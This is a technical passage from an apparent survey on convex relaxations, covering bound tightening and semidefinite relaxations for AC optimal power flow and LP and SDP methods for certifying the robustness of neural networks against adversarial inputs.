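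Bound tightening uses optimisation to find the reachable range of a variable. To tighten the upper limit on a voltage, it maximises that voltage over the relaxed feasible set. If the maximum is below the stated limit, it becomes the new limit. The relaxed set contains every real operating state, so the new limit cannot remove any of them. The procedure repeats this for the upper and lower limits of each chosen variable, then redraws the envelopes and starts again, because narrowing one range can narrow others.

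In *Strengthening AC Optimal Power Flow Relaxation through Offline Bound Tightening*, An, Crozier and Dey (2026) apply the procedure to a three-bus grid, using an LP relaxation built from McCormick envelopes. Voltage limits of 0.9 and 1.1 and an angle limit of 30° put s12 between −0.605 and 0.605. The first round lowers the upper limit only to 0.584. They then add linear inequalities that link c12 and s12 to the angle difference, and the second round narrows the range to [−0.545, 0.249]. Later rounds change little. The gap falls from 8.36% after the first round to 7.18% after the last.

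Tightening takes a lot of computation because there are so many problems to solve. For a grid with 1,500 lines, tightening the bounds on every c and s takes 6,000 optimisations per round. These can run in parallel, but An and colleagues still found that tightening took 99.4% of their computing time.

A common variant also requires the cost to be no higher than that of the best solution found so far. This removes some feasible operating states, but only ones that cost more than that solution, so the bound on the minimum cost remains valid. The resulting ranges are valid only for that cost function and cannot be used to prove that the grid has no feasible state.

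### Products of more than two voltages

Each entry in the SDP's matrix stands for a product of two voltages. The moment hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large SDPs, adds products of more voltages. If we split each voltage into its real and imaginary parts, a grid with n buses has 2n real variables. The second-order relaxation's matrix has a row for every product of up to two of these variables, so its entries stand for products of up to four.

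The longer products allow constraints to be multiplied by squared expressions. If a limit requires g ≥ 0, every real state also satisfies g·q² ≥ 0 for any linear expression q in the voltages. The second-order relaxation imposes this for all such q at once, which the basic SDP cannot do. Higher orders allow q to have a higher degree and exclude more false points.

According to *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations*, the relaxation can recover the exact global solution at a sufficiently high order, but only for very small systems. Larger systems have too many unknowns. For 118 buses, the basic SDP in real variables has a matrix with 236 rows, while the second-order matrix has 28,203 rows and about 135 million distinct unknowns.

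Most of those unknowns are products of voltages at distant buses that never appear together in an equation, and sparse versions leave many of them out. Molzahn and Hiskens add the higher-order constraints only near buses where the solution of the smaller relaxation doesn't match a real state. This is consistent with the earlier finding that small parts of a network cause most of the gap. Wang, Magron and Lasserre also leave out products that neither the equations nor the limits require, which let them prove an optimality gap below 1% on a 6,515-bus grid from PGLib, a public library of OPF test grids.

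### Gaps and run times on test grids

Researchers have improved the QC envelopes as well. *Tightening QC Relaxations of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2023) derives closer ones from the curvature of the sine and cosine and compares them with the standard envelopes on selected PGLib grids whose ranges had already gone through bound tightening. An and colleagues report gaps for their tightened LP on some of the same grids:

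| PGLib grid | QC | QC, closer envelopes | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| case3_lmbd | 0.8% | 0.26% | 1.54% |
| case39_epri | 0.3% | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| case118_ieee | 0.4% | 0.37% | 15.77% |
| case240_pserc | 2.5% | 2.13% | 0.82% |
| case300_ieee | 1.5% | 1.15% | 0.73% |

Small differences between the LP and QC results mean little, because the LP column averages ten demand profiles close to the standard one and the two groups tightened different variables. The large differences show that the type of relaxation does not determine which is tighter. The LP is far looser than the QC relaxation on the 118-bus grid, but tighter on the grids with 240 and 300 buses.

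Loading can affect the gap more than any refinement of the envelopes. The QC gap on PGLib's 118-bus grid is 0.4%, but it rises to 20.8% in the version with heavier loads. The closer envelopes reduce that to 14.47%. But heavy loads do not always make a relaxation loose, since the gap on the heavily loaded 300-bus grid is only 0.6%.

Comparing gaps across papers is risky even when the grids share a name. Riccardi and colleagues collect gaps of 0.07%, 0.08%, 0.34% and 11% for four strengthened relaxations on a 30-bus grid. The results use test cases from two libraries, PGLib and MATPOWER, which can set different limits on grids of the same size. The 11% gap may therefore reflect a harder test case rather than a weaker method.

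Run times have changed since the first comparisons. Coffrin and colleagues tested 93 cases in 2015 and found the SOCP and QC relaxations much faster and more reliable than the SDP with the solvers available then. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* timed the methods in 2026 on a 617-bus network and on random pieces of it, ten of each size. The full SDP was still more than ten times slower than the SOCP. The chordal version, which splits the matrix into overlapping blocks, took about as long as the SOCP, although its time grew somewhat faster with network size. The study recommends the chordal SDP as the default.

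That study maximised welfare, defined as the benefit to buyers minus the cost to sellers, and reports welfare values instead of optimality gaps. Because this is a maximisation problem, a lower value means a tighter bound. The QC relaxation gave a slightly lower value than the SOCP, but it used angle ranges estimated from random samples of operating states. Any finite sample can miss states that the grid can reach, so the QC envelopes may exclude some of them, and the resulting value is not a guaranteed bound.

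### Doing the expensive part in advance

An operator solves OPF for the same grid many times as demand changes. Ordinary bound tightening must be repeated each time, because bounds that hold for one demand may not hold for another. An and colleagues tighten the bounds once for a whole range of demands. They replace the fixed demand in each bus's power balance with a variable that can take any value in its historical range. The relaxed set then contains every operating state for every demand in that range, so the tightened bounds hold for all of them.

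They also store linear cuts that approximate the second-order cones. Each cut touches the cone and depends only on the cone's shape, so it holds for any demand as long as the line is in service. For a new demand, the program only has to load the stored limits and cuts and solve an LP.

The tests covered 21 PGLib grids with 3 to 793 buses. For each grid, An and colleagues drew ten demand profiles in which every active demand varied independently by up to 10%.

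| Method | Average gap | Average time per profile |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening and cuts computed for each profile | 3.80% | 2,566 s |
| Stored limits, new cuts | 3.96% | 24 s |
| Stored limits and stored cuts | 4.32% | 9.4 s |

Storing everything is about 272 times as fast as computing everything anew, excluding preparation. Preparation took 4,594 seconds per grid on average, so the method saves time overall from about the second profile onwards. A single 500-bus grid, where the time fell from eight and a half hours to 24 seconds, accounts for more than half of the 2,566-second average for computing everything anew. On the three-bus grid, the method was only about seven times as fast.

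The average gaps understate how much is lost by using stored limits instead of computing new ones for each demand profile. On the two largest grids, with 588 and 793 buses, tightening for a single profile ran into numerical problems and stopped after one or two rounds. The stored limits gave smaller gaps on these grids because the wider range of demands kept the variables' ranges from shrinking almost to a point. Without these two grids, the average gap is 3.58% for fresh computation and 4.33% for stored limits and cuts.

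The stored limits are valid for problems with the same lines, voltage limits and generator capacities, and with demands within the range chosen in advance. Generation costs can change freely because the tightening uses no limit on cost. One application An and colleagues suggest is contingency analysis, which checks the grid after it loses a component. But losing a line changes the power flow equations, so the limits would have to be computed separately for each line outage.

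### Predicting a bound with a neural network

Another way to save time is to skip the solver. Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck train neural networks, which they call dual conic proxies, to predict a solution of the SOCP's dual problem from the demands. The prediction will usually violate the dual constraints slightly, so it doesn't guarantee a bound by itself. A further calculation turns it into a feasible dual point, whose value is a lower bound on the cost by weak duality.

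A case with two generators shows how the repair works. Each can produce up to 2 units, at costs of 10 and 30 per unit, and demand is 3. The minimum cost is 2 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 50. The network predicts a price π for the requirement that generation equals demand, and for any π we get the lower bound

3π + min (10 − π)p1 + min (30 − π)p2,

with each output p between 0 and 2. Each minimum takes one comparison: p is 2 if the generator costs less than π and 0 if it costs more. A predicted price of 30 gives the exact bound, 50. Prices of 25 and 35 both give 45, so a poor prediction makes the bound weaker but not wrong.

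The SOCP needs one more step because the multipliers of a cone constraint must also lie in a cone. Raising one multiplier to at least the length of the vector formed by the others satisfies this condition. The limits on the remaining variables can then offset any imbalance that is left, as the limits on p do in the example.

The bound holds without verifying the network because the proof depends only on the repair. But on a grid where the SOCP is loose, even a perfect prediction leaves the same gap.

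### Proving that no operating state exists

If a relaxation is infeasible, the original problem is infeasible too. Proving this requires no cost function or local solver. Narimani and colleagues regard convex relaxations as the only rigorous way to certify that an OPF problem is infeasible.

A relaxation can have solutions even when the real problem has none. In the two-bus solar example of the previous section, the real grid has no state with a voltage within 10% of nominal, but the SOCP still returns one. Tightening the relaxation can prove that no such state exists. The voltage equation is u = 1.32 − 0.0512·ℓ, where u is the squared voltage and ℓ the squared current. The upper voltage limit requires u ≤ 1.21, so ℓ is at least 2.15. The lower limit requires u ≥ 0.81, so uℓ is at least 0.81 × 2.15 = 1.74, which contradicts the power equation, uℓ = 1. The proof uses one tightened range and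 one side of a McCormick envelope, neither of which is in Jabr's SOCP.

Narimani and colleagues use infeasibility to test whether an operator can move the grid from one state to another without breaking a limit on the way. The feasible set may consist of separate pieces, with no way to move between them by changing settings gradually. Failing to find a path does not prove that none exists, because a better search algorithm might find one.

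Their method starts with two feasible states, A and B, and looks for an infeasible point C on the straight line between them. The coordinates are the generators' active outputs and voltages. It then takes the plane through C perpendicular to the line. Every continuous path from A to B has to cross this plane, so if no feasible state lies on it, no feasible path connects them. To prove that the plane contains no feasible state, they add its equation to the QC relaxation and tighten the variables' ranges until the relaxed problem becomes infeasible or the ranges stop shrinking.

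The method proved that the feasible states form separate pieces on seven test systems with 3 to 118 buses. The proof took about six minutes for one of them, the heavily loaded 118-bus grid. Separate pieces may help explain why the QC gap on that grid is so large, because a convex set that contains both pieces must also contain the impossible states between them. States in different pieces can be close together. On the 30-bus grid, the voltages in states A and B differ by less than 0.02 of the nominal value at every bus.

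If the relaxed problem stays feasible, the test is inconclusive. The plane may cross a real feasible region, or all the remaining points may come from the relaxation. On a nine-bus grid whose feasible region has three separate pieces, the first plane ran through the third piece, so tightening the relaxation could not have proved that the plane contained no feasible points. The proof succeeded after Narimani and colleagues rotated the plane by 45°, an angle they found by trial and error.

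The method gave no certificate for many PGLib grids. For the standard 57-bus and 118-bus grids, earlier work had found feasible paths between particular pairs of states by linking convex restrictions, which are convex subsets of the feasible set. Each path proves that its two states lie in the same connected piece of the feasible set, but it is still unknown whether either grid's feasible set has other pieces.

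## Linear relaxations of neural networks and the barrier found in 2019

Power flow relaxations replace a product of voltages with an envelope, and neural network verifiers do much the same with the ReLU. If the weighted sum z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over that range. The upper line in the earlier two-neuron example is the third inequality with l = −2 and u = 2.

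Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, added this relaxation of the whole network to an exact solver that searches over the on and off states of the neurons. This let the solver handle larger networks, but Ehlers found it fragile, and it often ran out of time on difficult properties of a digit classifier. Many later verifiers used the triangle relaxation without the search.

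### Ranges from earlier layers

The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so halving both l and u divides it by four. If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the neuron is stable and a single line describes it exactly. The tightness of the relaxation therefore depends on the ranges, as with the McCormick envelope.

When each input has its own interval, a verifier can compute the ranges of the first layer exactly. It has to compute every later range from the triangles of the layers before it. Wide triangles give wide ranges, which make the next layer's triangles wider still. Salman and colleagues warn that this build-up can be a problem in very deep or recurrent networks.

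Adding a third neuron to the earlier example shows the effect. As before, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

margin = 1.4 + h1 − h3.

When h3 is zero, the margin is at least 1.4. When h3 is positive, the margin equals 2.4 − h2, which is at least 0.4 because h2 never exceeds 2. The true minimum is 0.4, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

The triangle for h3 needs a range for h1 + h2 − 1. The lower limit is −1. The upper limit u is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 if it is computed from the intervals of h1 and h2, and 2 if it is computed from their upper lines. The true maximum is 1. The upper edge of the triangle is h3 ≤ u(h1 + h2)/(u + 1), which bound propagation turns into a lower bound of 1.4 − 2u/(u + 1) on the margin.

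| Source of the upper limit | u | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals of h1 and h2 | 3 | −0.1 | inconclusive |
| Upper lines of h1 and h2 | 2 | 0.067 | certified |
| True range | 1 | 0.4 | certified |

The three rows differ only in the range of one neuron. With the true range, the relaxation is exact.

### Substituting lines backwards

An LP solver could minimise the margin over all the triangles at once. Bound propagation avoids the solver by allowing each neuron only one lower and one upper line and working backwards from the output. Take the example with u = 2. A large h3 lowers the margin, so the verifier replaces h3 with its upper line, 2(h1 + h2)/3, which leaves

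margin ≥ 1.4 + h1/3 − 2h2/3.

Now h1 has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with a lower line, here h1 ≥ 0. The coefficient of h2 is negative, so h2 gets its upper line, (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. The result contains only the inputs:

margin ≥ 1.4 − (x1 − x2 + 2)/3.

The right side is smallest at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, where it equals 0.067. Solving the LP with the full triangles gives the same value. In general, the backward pass ends with an expression a·x + b. If each input can differ from its nominal value in x0 by at most ε, the minimum is a·x0 + b − ε(|a1| + |a2| + …), so the last step needs no solver either.

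*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a general form of the method. The earlier Fast-Lin required each neuron's lower line to be parallel to its upper one. CROWN drops that requirement and also handles smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, by drawing one line above the curve and one below. DeepPoly, a verifier published by another group in 2019, computes the same bounds.

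Each neuron's range needs its own backward pass, so computing time grows with the square of the number of layers. A verifier can save time by stopping each pass after a few layers and using the ranges already computed there. Stopping after one layer gives interval bound propagation (IBP), the fastest and loosest version. Solving LPs is far slower. Salman and colleagues estimate that, at 10 seconds per LP, bounding 10,000 neurons for ten images would take one processor about 11 days.

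### Adjusting the lower line

The triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but bound propagation can use only one line. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN picks one of the two edges, whichever leaves less area below the upper line. Since this rule considers each neuron by itself, it can be a poor choice for the margin. Keep the first layer of the example and let

margin = 0.5 + h1 + h2 − x1.

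(A network can carry x1 to its output through a neuron that is always on.) The true minimum is 0.5, because h1 + h2 is at least 0 and at least 2·x1, and so at least x1. Replacing h1 and h2 with lower lines of slopes α1 and α2 and minimising over the inputs gives the bound

0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

If each slope is 0 or 1, the bound is −0.5, whichever edges the verifier picks. Setting both slopes to 0.5 raises the bound to 0.5, the true minimum.

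α-CROWN, the method of *Fast and Complete* (2020), improves the slopes by gradient ascent and can stop at any time with a valid bound. It runs in parallel on graphics processors, and a complete verifier built on it was up to five times as fast as the best alternatives of the time.

The search is much slower than a single round of bound propagation. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, ran α-CROWN on 100 digit images, using a network with GELU activations. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and is common in language models. With its initial lines, α-CROWN certified 64 images in a total of 6.7 seconds on four processor cores. Optimising the lines raised the number certified to 70 but took 3,488 seconds.

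### The same calculation in the dual problem

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, derived this kind of bound from the dual of the LP with triangles. They set the dual multipliers by a fixed rule instead of solving the LP, which still gives a valid bound.

The rule amounts to a backward pass, in which a positive multiplier is multiplied by the slope of the neuron's upper line and a negative one by the slope of its lower line. In the three-neuron example, h3 has a coefficient of −1 in the margin, so its multiplier is 1. Its upper line has slope 2/3, which gives 2/3 for the sum inside h3. Going back through the weights gives 2/3 for h2 and 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 for h1, because h1 also appears directly in the margin. Multiplying by the slopes of h2's upper line and h1's lower line then gives 1/3 for the sum inside h2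 and 0 for the sum inside h1. Apart from the sign, these are the coefficients from the substitution above, so the bound is again 0.067. Salman and colleagues prove the correspondence in general. Depending on the lower slopes, Wong and Kolter's algorithm reproduces the bounds of Fast-Lin or CROWN.

Wong and Kolter also propose using the bound as a detector that flags every input whose prediction it cannot certify. The detector catches all adversarial examples within the chosen perturbation size, including those from unknown attacks, but also flags some harmless inputs.

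### A common limit

The best bound from the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues is the same as that of the LP with triangles, even though the method starts from the exact ReLU equations. This follows from the theorem of Salman and colleagues mentioned earlier.

When multipliers replace the equations between neurons, each neuron contributes a separate problem, which is to minimise μz − λh over the neuron's range, where h = ReLU(z) and μ and λ are multipliers. This expression is linear in z and h, so its minimum over the triangle occurs at a corner. All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so minimising over the exact graph gives the same value as minimising over the triangle.

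The theorem shows that, for given ranges, no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can give a higher bound than the LP with triangles, whether the method works with the original problem or the dual. The result extends to other activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid, if the smallest convex set containing the function's graph replaces the triangle. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

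In the three-neuron example, the barrier is at 0.067. A range with u = 1 would make the bound exact, but no single-neuron method can prove an upper limit below 2, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies both first-layer triangles and gives h1 + h2 − 1 = 2.

The theorem does not determine how far the barrier lies from the true minimum on real networks. To measure that gap, Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve an LP for each end of every neuron's range and then for the final margins. These LPs took most of the 22 CPU-years mentioned earlier. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's faster algorithm, an attack program and an exact MILP solver that had up to an hour per problem. The table shows some of their results on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images that the network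 misclassifies, either unmodified or after an attack. The other columns give the share that each method failed to certify.

| Training | ε | Attack | MILP | LP for every range | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certifiability | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving all the LPs certified about 10% more of the images on the first two networks and 1% more on the third. On the network trained against attacks, the MILP solver certified at least 27% of the images that the LPs could not, so these additional images are robust even though no single-neuron relaxation can prove it.

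In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε that each method could certify, using ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For MNIST networks trained ordinarily or against attacks, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. For CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.5 to 2. Part of this gap may be due to the attack, which gives only an upper limit on the safe ε. But solving the full set of LPs reduced the gap only slightly, and in 2019 this was strong evidence that faster or slightly better single-neuron relaxations would not be enough.

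### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that a verifier describes each layer by a separate range for each neuron, ignoring that some combinations of values never occur. It does not cover methods that relate neurons to each other, such as SDP relaxations and multi-neuron constraints, or methods that split unstable neurons into cases. These methods are not better in every respect; for example, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the SDP relaxation when a layer has only one neuron.

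A typical LP verifier computes the ranges by a method that needs less computation than solving an LP for each one, and then keeps them fixed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that α-CROWN can give better bounds than such a verifier if it optimises the ranges and the final margin together. α-CROWN can then get closer to the barrier without solving millions of LPs, but it does not cross it, because solving an LP for every range already gives the narrowest ranges that single-neuron relaxations allow.

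The theorem also does not imply a large gap on every network. In the last row of the table, even Wong and Kolter's algorithm comes within four percentage points of the exact result, because that network was trained for use with their bound.

### Training for certifiability

Bound propagation uses only simple arithmetic, so a training program can compute how each weight affects the bound. For every training image, the program calculates lower bounds on the margins and adjusts the weights to raise those bounds rather than the margins at the image itself. Wong and Kolter trained networks this way.

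Training a network for certifiability can make it more robust as well as easier to certify. For the network in the last row of the table, the MILP solver reached a definite answer for every image and found that 14.5% were misclassified or vulnerable. For the network trained against attacks, the figure was at least 15.9%, because the attack alone found that many. But training for certifiability reduces accuracy on unmodified images. The error on them was 4.1%, compared with 2.1% after ordinary training, and it rose to 15.7% when the training used ε = 0.2 and to 39.2% at ε = 0.3.

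Jovanović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter relaxations generally produced networks with lower certified robustness. They trained several networks on four datasets with five relaxations, and no tight relaxation consistently outperformed the loose intervals of IBP. This is unexpected, because a tighter relaxation penalises the network less for violations that exist only in the relaxation.

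They argue that training also needs a loss that gradients can reduce reliably. Some tight relaxations make the loss jump when a weight changes slightly, or make it very sensitive to such changes, while IBP has neither problem.

CROWN's bound can jump because of how it chooses the lower line. A single neuron h = ReLU(z), with z = x + b and x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0 when b is close to zero. If b is slightly negative, CROWN uses the line h ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 0. If b is slightly positive, it uses h ≥ z and gets b − 1, which is nearly −1. The bound drops by almost 1 as b increases through zero, although the network hardly changes. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

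*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this explanation and treats high sensitivity as a sign of many local minima. It proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which would turn the jump in the example into a gradual decline. The paper also notes that the leading training methods shrink the IBP intervals until they are no longer valid bounds, because valid ones restrict the network too much. The final certificate is still valid as long as a sound verifier checks the trained network.

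Training can also make a network easier to verify with one kind of bound but not with another. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, tested nine networks trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple bound, which certified between 29% and 77.5% of the images, depending on the network. α-CROWN certified at most 24.5% on any of them. The simple bound certified no images on five networks without such training. These tests allowed inputs within a ball around each image, a shape that puts α-CROWN at a disadvantage.

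### New lines for other activation functions

α-CROWN needs a hand-made family of lines for each activation function, or else it has to break the function into simpler parts, which can make the bounds loose. Kern and colleagues replace this work with one rule in a method they call SLiR. For a function f over the range from l to u and any slope m, the line mx + b lies above f if b is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the range.

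For tanh between −1 and 2 and a slope of 0.5, that maximum occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope 0.5, at x ≈ ±0.88. The largest of the four values is 0.266, at x ≈ 0.88, so tanh(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.266. The smallest value gives the lower line. Since every slope gives a valid line, a gradient search can vary the slope freely. If no formula gives the points with the required slope, SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise linear functions and then uses them to calculate how far to shift the lines.

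Kern and colleagues compared the methods on 100 MNIST images for each activation function. The last three columns count certified images.

| Activation | No attack found | α-CROWN | Best other earlier method | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, comes from LiSHT alone (86 against 11). The gains are small for GELU and absent for Swish, where earlier methods already had good bounding lines. On CIFAR-10, no method certified any image for the LiSHT network. For GELU, the attack failed on 60 images, of which SLiR certified 21 and the best earlier method 20. SLiR relaxes each neuron separately, so the 2019 barrier applies to it too.

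### Keeping the shape of a layer

Chiu and colleagues instead change the set over which the lines must be valid. α-CROWN describes the sums in a layer by a box, with one range per neuron, and with the best slopes its lines give the tightest bound that the box allows. A tighter bound on the layer therefore requires a smaller set.

The box is an especially loose approximation when the allowed inputs form a ball, which limits the total size of the change rather than the change in each pixel. In n dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

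SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, reduces this loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Such an ellipsoid fits poorly when the sums in a layer are strongly related. Suppose x1 and x2 lie in a disc of radius 1, and a layer computes z1 = x1 and z2 = x1 + 0.1·x2. The two sums never differ by more than 0.1. The input (1, 0) gives z1 = z2 = 1, so the ellipse must contain (1, 1) and, by symmetry, (1, −1), where the sums differ by 2.

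The new method adds the layer's equations to the description, so it allows only sums that some input in the disc produces. In later layers, it applies the equations to an outer approximation of the previous layer's outputs. The exact condition for a line to be valid over such a set is semidefinite and takes too much computation to check for large networks. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition on the rows of the matrix, which a graphics processor can check quickly. The stricter condition guarantees that a line is valid, but it also rules out some valid lines.

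The theorem of Salman and colleagues does not limit this method, because the equations link the neurons of a layer. On the five networks without small Lipschitz constants, some of which come from Salman and colleagues' benchmark, the method certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method. The largest gain was on an MNIST network trained against attacks, where α-CROWN certified no images, SDP-CROWN 33% and the new method 90.5%. The attack results imply that no method can certify more than 98.5% of the images on that network. The smallest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, where the share certified rose from 34.5% to 51.5% and the time per image from about 7 to 21 seconds. On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the method certified 2 to 11.5 points more than SDP-CROWN.

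In all these tests, the allowed inputs formed a ball. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for separate limits on each pixel, as in the 2019 experiment. The gain there could be much smaller, because a box describes those inputs exactly.

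## Semidefinite relaxations of neural networks since 2018

The 2019 barrier limits methods that describe each neuron separately. Semidefinite relaxations also describe products of neurons, so the barrier does not apply to them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that later work treats as standard.

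### A ReLU in quadratic form

The equation h = max(0, z) holds exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition makes h equal to 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of these. An input x between l and u satisfies another quadratic condition, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The rest of the construction is the same as for power grids. We put a 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs into a vector v, and treat the products in the matrix P = vvᵀ as the unknowns. All the constraints are then linear in P, except that P must be positive semidefinite and have rank one. Dropping the rank condition leaves an SDP.

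A short calculation shows what this costs. Let Z be the matrix's value for z². In a real network Z equals z², but the SDP only guarantees that Z is at least z². Because h² = hz, the matrix's value for (h − z/2)² is Z/4. It cannot be smaller than the actual square of h − z/2, so

h ≤ (z + √Z)/2.

If Z = z², the right side equals (z + |z|)/2, which is the ReLU. The relaxation is loose only to the extent that Z can exceed z².

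For a single neuron, the SDP's upper limit on the output is no tighter than that of the triangle relaxation. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the SDP allows an output of up to 0.87 at z = 0, while the triangle allows up to 0.75. The two limits coincide when the range is symmetric about zero.

### Two neurons together

The advantage appears when neurons share inputs. In the two-neuron example, the sums are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The LP allows both neurons to output 1.5 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin.

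The SDP has entries X1 and X2 for the squares of the inputs, each at most 1. Adding the squares of the two sums cancels the cross terms, so

Z1 + Z2 = 2X1 + 2X2 ≤ 4.

Separate ranges would allow Z1 and Z2 to be 4 each. With a total of 4, √Z1 + √Z2 is at most 2√2, and adding the limits for the two neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + (√Z1 + √Z2)/2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2.41 = 0.09, which certifies the system. The true minimum is 0.5, so the bound is about 0.41 too low.

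Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the LP and SDP bounds can grow with the size of the network. They take one layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of −1 or 1, and bound the sum of the outputs. The LP's upper bound is at least md/2, because at zero input it allows every neuron to output d/2, half its maximum. The SDP's upper bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d are equal, the LP bound is looser by a factor that grows like √d.

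### Results on trained networks

They then tested the SDP on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.1, using three networks trained in different ways. The attack column gives the share of images on which an attack succeeded, and the other two give the share left uncertified.

| Training | Attack | SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| To limit the network's gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To make LP bounds tight | 18% | 20% | 22% |
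| Against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The LP works only on the network trained for it. For a typical image, 20% of that network's hidden neurons are unstable, compared with 75% on the first network. The SDP does well on all three networks, although none was trained for it, and it certifies slightly more than the LP even on the network trained for the LP.

The 100% in the last row overstates the weakness of the LP. This network has several hidden layers, and both methods used ranges from simple interval arithmetic, which become wide in deeper layers. The SDP needs such ranges too. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the quadratic range constraints on the hidden layers, the SDP failed on more than 90% of the images. Without these constraints, the matrix entries that represent squares can become much larger than the actual squares.

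The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the LP took about 5. The gap widens for larger networks, because the SDP's matrix has a row for every input and every neuron. Most solvers use an interior-point method, which factorises matrices of this size at every step. Factorising a matrix with n rows takes about n³ operations, so doubling the number of neurons makes each step take about eight times as long. Memory is also a limit, because for 65,000 neurons one such matrix has about 2 billion distinct entries and fills about 17 gigabytes.

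### From an exact program to the standard SDP

The standard SDP leaves out more than the rank condition. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022), Brown, Schmerling and colleagues start from an exact convex formulation and show how the known relaxations weaken it.

They split each sum z into two non-negative parts, h and r = h − z, whose product is zero. When the neuron is on, h equals z and r is zero, and when it is off, h is zero and r equals −z. They also split the inputs this way and add a slack variable for each inequality, so that every unknown is non-negative.

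In a real state, the matrix of products is M = wwᵀ for a vector w without negative entries. The exact program requires M to be completely positive, which means that M = BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries. Together with the network's equations, this condition ensures that M is an average of matrices from real states. The margin is linear in M, so an average can't have a lower margin than every state in it. Brown and colleagues also prove that their set of constraints is minimal, meaning that removing any one of them would misrepresent the network.

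This program is convex but still NP-hard. Even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. A MILP puts the difficulty into its whole-number variables, and the completely positive program puts all of it into the condition on M. This condition can be weakened in steps:

| Program | Condition on M | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Completely positive | M = BBᵀ, no negative entry in B | nothing |
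| Doubly non-negative (DNN) | positive semidefinite, no negative entry in M | the sign condition on B |
| Standard SDP | positive semidefinite | the sign condition on M |

Each step enlarges the feasible set, so the lower bound cannot rise. The last step removes the condition that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product.

In the two-neuron example, the entry for r1r2 at the standard SDP's optimum is −0.21, which is impossible in any real state. Requiring the products of h1, h2, r1 and r2 to be non-negative raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.09 to 0.19. The full doubly non-negative relaxation also restricts products that involve the input limits, which may raise the bound further.

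The effect can be much larger. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which leaving out the sign condition on M produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴. The doubly non-negative relaxation is an SDP with an extra inequality for every entry of the matrix, so it is slow to solve. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with only 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each.

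### Low-rank solutions and their certificates

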